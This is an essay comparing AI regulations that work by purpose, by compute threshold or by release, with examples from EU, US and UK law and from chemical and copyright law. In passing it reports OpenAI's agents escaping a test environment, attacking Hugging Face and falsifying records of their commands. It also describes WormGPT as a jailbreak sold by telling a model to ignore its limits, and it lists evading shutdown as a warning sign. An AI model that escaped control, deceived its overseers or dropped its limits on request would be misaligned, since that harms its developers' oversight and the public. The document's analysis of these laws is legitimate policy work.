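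The advertisement was nearly worthless, though, as evidence of what the product could do. Admitting to a bad purpose normally hurts the person who does it, but this seller was using the admission to attract customers, so he had good reason to exaggerate. In 2025 another security company, Cato Networks, examined two newer services that used the WormGPT name. One ran on Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and the other on Mixtral, from Mistral. The Grok version apparently relied on instructions telling the model to ignore its usual limits, so its customers were paying for a jailbreak of an existing model, sold under a frightening name.

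The reseller's purpose did not change Grok's weights, so it makes more sense to judge the reseller's service than the model, since the service has its own operator, users and safeguards. xAI may still deserve criticism if its safeguards were easy to bypass, but not for the reseller's aims.

After the publicity, the original seller tried to change his declared purpose. He told the journalist Brian Krebs that he had blocked some subjects, including ransomware and financial crime, and wanted people to see WormGPT as uncensored instead of criminal. If the blocks worked, they gave future victims some protection. The new label alone would have given them much less, because his existing customers already knew why they had bought the tool. He closed the service in August 2023 and blamed the attention it had received.

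## How laws choose between the three tests

A regulator or prosecutor has to prove something specific about a model, such as what the developer promises in its brochure, how much computing power went into the model or when the developer released it. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, uses purpose, capability and release as tests for different duties.

### Three triggers in the EU AI Act

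Purpose determines whether an AI system is "high-risk", a label that brings duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The act lists uses in sensitive areas, including hiring, policing, border control and water supply, and a system is usually high-risk if its provider intends it for one of those uses. The intended purpose is what the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents, so regulators don't have to find out what anyone privately wanted. Vera and Martin, who published the same pump model with the same notes for opposite reasons, would have the same intended purpose.

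Providers of high-risk systems must also plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. But foreseeable misuse doesn't make a system high-risk. A system that monitors water pressure for safety can be high-risk, but the act's preamble excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. So a model for finding flaws in pump software would probably not count as high-risk, however useful it was to a saboteur.

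The act also gives some weight to disclaimers. If a customer turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one, the customer takes over the provider's duties. The original provider must normally hand over documentation to help, unless it clearly specified that nobody was to use its system that way.

Denying intent is less useful against some outright bans. The act prohibits certain manipulative systems that have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour and that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, so a regulator who can prove the effect doesn't need to prove the objective.

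The act applies the capability test to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. A model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Capabilities are hard to measure, so the act presumes a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if it is equally capable. Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

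Most of these duties start when the provider places the model on the EU market, which means first supplying it there in the course of a commercial activity. Giving the weights away can count, since the act doesn't require payment. A hobbyist like Kilcher might argue that his upload wasn't commercial.

### Research, open weights and internal use in Europe

The AI Act exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, even if the developer plans to sell the model later. This second exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The test that OpenAI's agents escaped from was meant to be isolated, so it looks more like exempt laboratory work, although other laws still apply to the break-in.

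The act's open-source exemption spares providers of general-purpose models from writing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Models with systemic risk don't get the exemption, and the act still covers open-source systems that are high-risk or prohibited.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines also require the licence to be genuinely free, so a licence restricted to research doesn't qualify. The same guidelines suggest that someone who alters a model becomes the provider of a new one only if they use more than about a third of the computing power that trained the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so the person who makes an open-weight model most dangerous usually wouldn't have a provider's duties.

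Internal use is harder to classify. According to the preamble, the duties for general-purpose models don't apply to a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The next sentence adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. That could mean the act covers the most capable models even when they stay inside the company, or only that they get no special leniency once they are on the market. A preamble helps courts interpret a law but can't create a duty that the articles lack, so the second reading seems safer.

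A company that uses an unreleased model to help run its public chatbot may therefore have duties for that model, while a company that uses one only to design its successor has a better case for exemption. This is awkward because METR's study of Anthropic suggests that designing successors is the most important internal use. The act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so Amodei's imagined secret model for an army would be exempt because of its purpose.

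### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, explicitly covers internal use. It applies to frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. It places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The law is concerned with "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of such a model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must be a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have done at least one of the following:

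- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

"Storage" means that the law covers even weights in a vault.

Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage these risks, including the risk that a model they use internally will get around their oversight. They must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. To fine a developer, the attorney general must prove that it failed to publish or report what the law requires, made a misleading statement about the risk, or broke its own framework. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.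 A developer can lower its risk of being fined by promising little in its framework, since vague commitments are hard to break.

SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. Loss of control over a model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk is also reportable, but nobody died and the damage was apparently far below $1 billion. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents falsified some records of their commands, but a lawyer could argue that such small and obvious attempts didn't raise the risk of catastrophe.

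SB 53 also uses a version of marginal risk. It disregards information from a model if people can find much the same information somewhere other than a foundation model, so a developer can't excuse its model by pointing to a rival's. At least for dangerous information, this prevents developers from each adding a little danger and treating the last release as the baseline.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's SB 53, and both laws have the same main triggers, 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. The RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

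The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 relied more on release. It would have prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths, but they could still have trained the same model and kept it. The final law replaced the prohibition with disclosure requirements, which are less demanding but apply earlier.

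### A ban on development

None of these laws bans developers from training a model because it would be too capable. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in Congress in September 2026, would. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* lists developing, deploying, acquiring and distributing superintelligence among the banned acts. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* adds owning and funding it, so a superintelligent model would be illegal even if its developer kept it private and never ran it again.

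Sanders and Casar, the sponsors of a bill to ban AI superintelligence, count an AI as superintelligent if it outperforms humans at most kinds of thinking or could destroy or disempower humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Three weeks before the bill's introduction, they had proposed a broader definition in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covering systems that merely match human abilities across a broad range of tasks or that someone could easily modify to do so.

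The bill would also pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department had staff and safety rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* puts the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, which the department's secretary would adjust every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system above the threshold, or deploy an unreleased one. Read literally, the ban on modification would stop a developer from retraining a public model to repair its refusals. After the pause, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

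Executives and people outside companies who recklessly broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone wanted a catastrophe. But they would have to show that a system met the definition, and the best evidence would come from testing a system that someone had already built. To let authorities act sooner, the bill also covers systems with warning signs of superintelligence. HK01's examples are evading shutdown commands, recursive self-improvement, making unauthorised cyberattacks and helping to design weapons of mass destruction.

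These warning signs make the ban easier to apply, but they may also make it too broad. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. The sponsors' announcement, which Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints, claims that current models can get around restrictions to hack computers, create new viruses and automate AI research. But the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a developer might be able to repair a model instead of destroying it. Repair is possible only if the dangerous capability can be separated from useful ones, which is doubtful for hacking.

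Developers abroad could evade the ban most easily. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and to use measures such as export controls against these developers. A domestic team with a more efficient training method could stay below 10²⁵ operations during the pause, but the permanent ban would still apply to it.

As of late November 2026, the bill was still in committee in both the Senate (S. 5493) and the House (H.R. 10538). Democrats won control of both chambers on 3 November, and the next day Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor, urged her party to prioritize the measures. But if the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. President Trump told the United Nations that he wanted to encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds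 vote in both chambers.

### Chemicals and the purposes they serve

The sponsors compare the prison terms they propose with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Chemical weapons are a closer parallel for most models, because many dangerous chemicals also have ordinary uses. For example, waterworks disinfect drinking water with chlorine, which armies used as a poison gas in the First World War.

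The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines chemical weapons by purpose. It treats every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons. States that join may not develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and must make it a crime for people under their jurisdiction to do so.

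The condition about types and quantities makes a false declaration harder to defend. A town that treats its own water can explain a few tonnes of chlorine but not a few hundred grams of sarin, a nerve agent with no role in water treatment. The convention also limits each country to one tonne of the most dangerous listed chemicals, whatever permitted purpose the country gives.

Because the definition depends on purpose, it also covers poisons that aren't on the convention's lists. In 2018, attackers used a Novichok nerve agent against the former spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England. The agent was a chemical weapon under the definition even though the convention didn't list Novichok agents until 2020.

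Governments can still evade the rule by hiding a weapons programme inside a chemical industry that has a reason to hold the ingredients. The rule can also cover too much. American prosecutors charged Carol Anne Bond under the law that implements the convention after she put irritant chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of her husband's lover, who burned her thumb. Bond plainly had no permitted purpose, so a literal reading made the chemicals a weapon. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had not clearly meant the law to cover such a local crime.

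A similar rule for AI could presume that a model with dangerous skills is a weapon unless its maker shows that it has a permitted purpose and a design that fits that purpose. The "type" criterion carries over fairly well, since a model for repairing pumps doesn't need information on how to make nerve agents. The "quantity" criterion doesn't carry over well, because a saboteur with one copy of the weights can make a thousand more for almost nothing, so inspectors wouldn't learn much from counting copies. The amount of computing power someone rents to run the model would be a better clue.

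### From video recorders to internet providers

US copyright law starts from the opposite presumption, that a tool with lawful uses is acceptable even if many people misuse it. Film studios sued Sony because people could use its Betamax video recorder to copy films illegally. In 1984 the Supreme Court sided with Sony because the recorder was also "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", such as recording a television programme to watch later. This is a capability test, but a product passes if it can be put to enough lawful uses, as nearly every general-purpose model can.

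File-sharing companies later relied on the Betamax ruling. In *Grokster* (2005), the court held that they could be liable, even though their software had lawful uses, if they had actively encouraged people to break the law. The companies had promoted unlawful uses by advertising to users of earlier illegal-copying services. They also had not built filters, and they made more money the more people used their software.

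The court narrowed this kind of liability in March 2026. Record companies had sent the internet provider Cox 163,148 notices in about two years, linking its subscribers' connections to illegal copying. Cox cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, while disconnecting hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. It claimed its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement reported to it. A jury had awarded the record companies $1 billion.

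In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court sided with Cox. The majority opinion requires a copyright owner to prove that a provider intended its service to be used for infringement. The owner can prove this only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it. Knowing that some customers will break the law isn't enough, even if the provider does little to stop them. The law professor Ochoa writes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority seems to have rejected an older standard, under which knowing about infringement and materially contributing to it could be enough.

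Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox wasn't liable but thought the majority had made the rule too easy to evade. Under that rule, a provider could knowingly sell a connection to someone whose previous provider had cut him off because he had pirated for years. She would have kept liability for aiding and abetting, where courts can sometimes infer intent from knowledge. For example, someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will use it to shoot somebody, may have intentionally aided the shooting even without wanting it.

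A similar rule for models would protect the waterworks firm, even if at least one of the 50,000 downloads almost certainly went to a saboteur. Sotomayor's version would probably protect it too. She cites a 2025 case in which gun manufacturers knew that some dealers' unlawful sales supplied Mexican drug cartels, but the court found this knowledge too general to show intent. The firm likewise wouldn't know which of its users was the saboteur.

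WormGPT's first seller would be much easier to prosecute because he advertised to criminals on a hacking forum. If he had sold the same chatbot quietly under a dull name, a prosecutor would have needed to show that it had little use besides crime. The inducement rule therefore penalises a seller for being open about his aims as well as for his conduct.

The law firm Knobbe Martens writes in *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability* that *Cox* may matter for generative AI services. But the ruling concerns copyright, and a town that lost its water would more likely sue for negligence, which doesn't require proof that the developer wanted the harm.

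### Tools made for child abuse images

The UK has proposed an AI-specific purpose rule. The government introduced the Crime and Policing Bill in February 2025, and the House of Commons passed it that June. The bill would make it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a child sexual abuse image generator, which it defines as anything made or adapted for creating such images or helping to create them. The maximum sentence would be five years in prison.

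A model on one man's laptop would be enough for a prosecution if prosecutors could prove what he made or adapted it for. They would not have to find an image that the model had produced or show that he had given it to anyone. The offence covers an unreleased model, as a capability test would, but only because of the model's purpose.

The word "adapted" matters because offenders rarely build an image model from scratch. They can train a general open-weight model further on abuse images. The bill effectively treats the result as a new tool with a new purpose, much as a defender of Kroes and van de Poel might. The general model's developer would not commit the offence merely because someone could alter it this way. The training images would also be strong evidence of the offender's purpose, since an offender could hardly give an innocent reason for using them.

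The purpose rule would miss general models that produce abuse images without any adaptation, because their developers didn't make them for that. A rule based on what models can do would need somebody to test them, and a tester who got a model to produce the images could be breaking the law against making them. In November 2025 the government proposed an exception that would let approved AI developers and child-protection organisations carry out these tests.

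### How the rules fail in different cases

No single trigger covers every case. The table applies a simple version of each trigger to three models. Only the middle model is large enough to exceed a compute threshold.

| Model | Made for a bad purpose | Above a compute threshold | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gang's small model for wrecking pumps, kept private | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
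| A large internal model that breaks out of a test | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| A waterworks firm's small model, published for download | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

The main weakness of purpose rules is that people can disclaim a harmful purpose, though lawmakers have found some ways to limit this. The chemical weapons treaty compares the declared purpose with what someone holds, the EU accepts proof of effect for some bans, and the UK offence considers how someone made or altered a tool. These methods don't help when an honest purpose and a bad one require the same design, as with tools for finding security flaws. Evidence of purpose is also little help with accidents. OpenAI, for example, had a legitimate reason to test its agents' hacking skills.

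Compute thresholds become both too broad and too narrow over time. More ordinary models exceed them as hardware gets cheaper, while better training methods let developers get dangerous capabilities with less computing power. Suppose the computing power needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 10²⁵ in a little over two years. Unless California revised its threshold, a new model could then fall well below it while being as capable as one just above it today.

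Specialised models can be dangerous far below the threshold. The drug-discovery model that proposed 40,000 toxic molecules ran on a small company's own server. Lowering the threshold far enough to include it would also include a huge number of harmless models. California's revenue test has a related problem, since a small company with sales far below $500 million can train a dangerous specialised model.

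Release triggers are easier to prove because a download page or customer contract leaves a record. But they don't cover harm during training and testing, and they can give developers a reason not to release their best models. A company that earns enough by using a model internally, for instance to develop other products, may avoid most of the duties by never offering it to anyone.

Lawmakers can combine triggers by requiring a model to meet all three conditions or any one of them. The first kind of rule would cover none of the three models in the table, while the second would cover all of them, along with every harmless model that somebody had released. The broader rule may be acceptable when the duty is light, such as telling a regulator that the model exists or protecting its weights. It would be unfair as a ground for prison, which is why the UK offence requires proof of what a tool was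 for and the Sanders and Casar bill requires recklessness.
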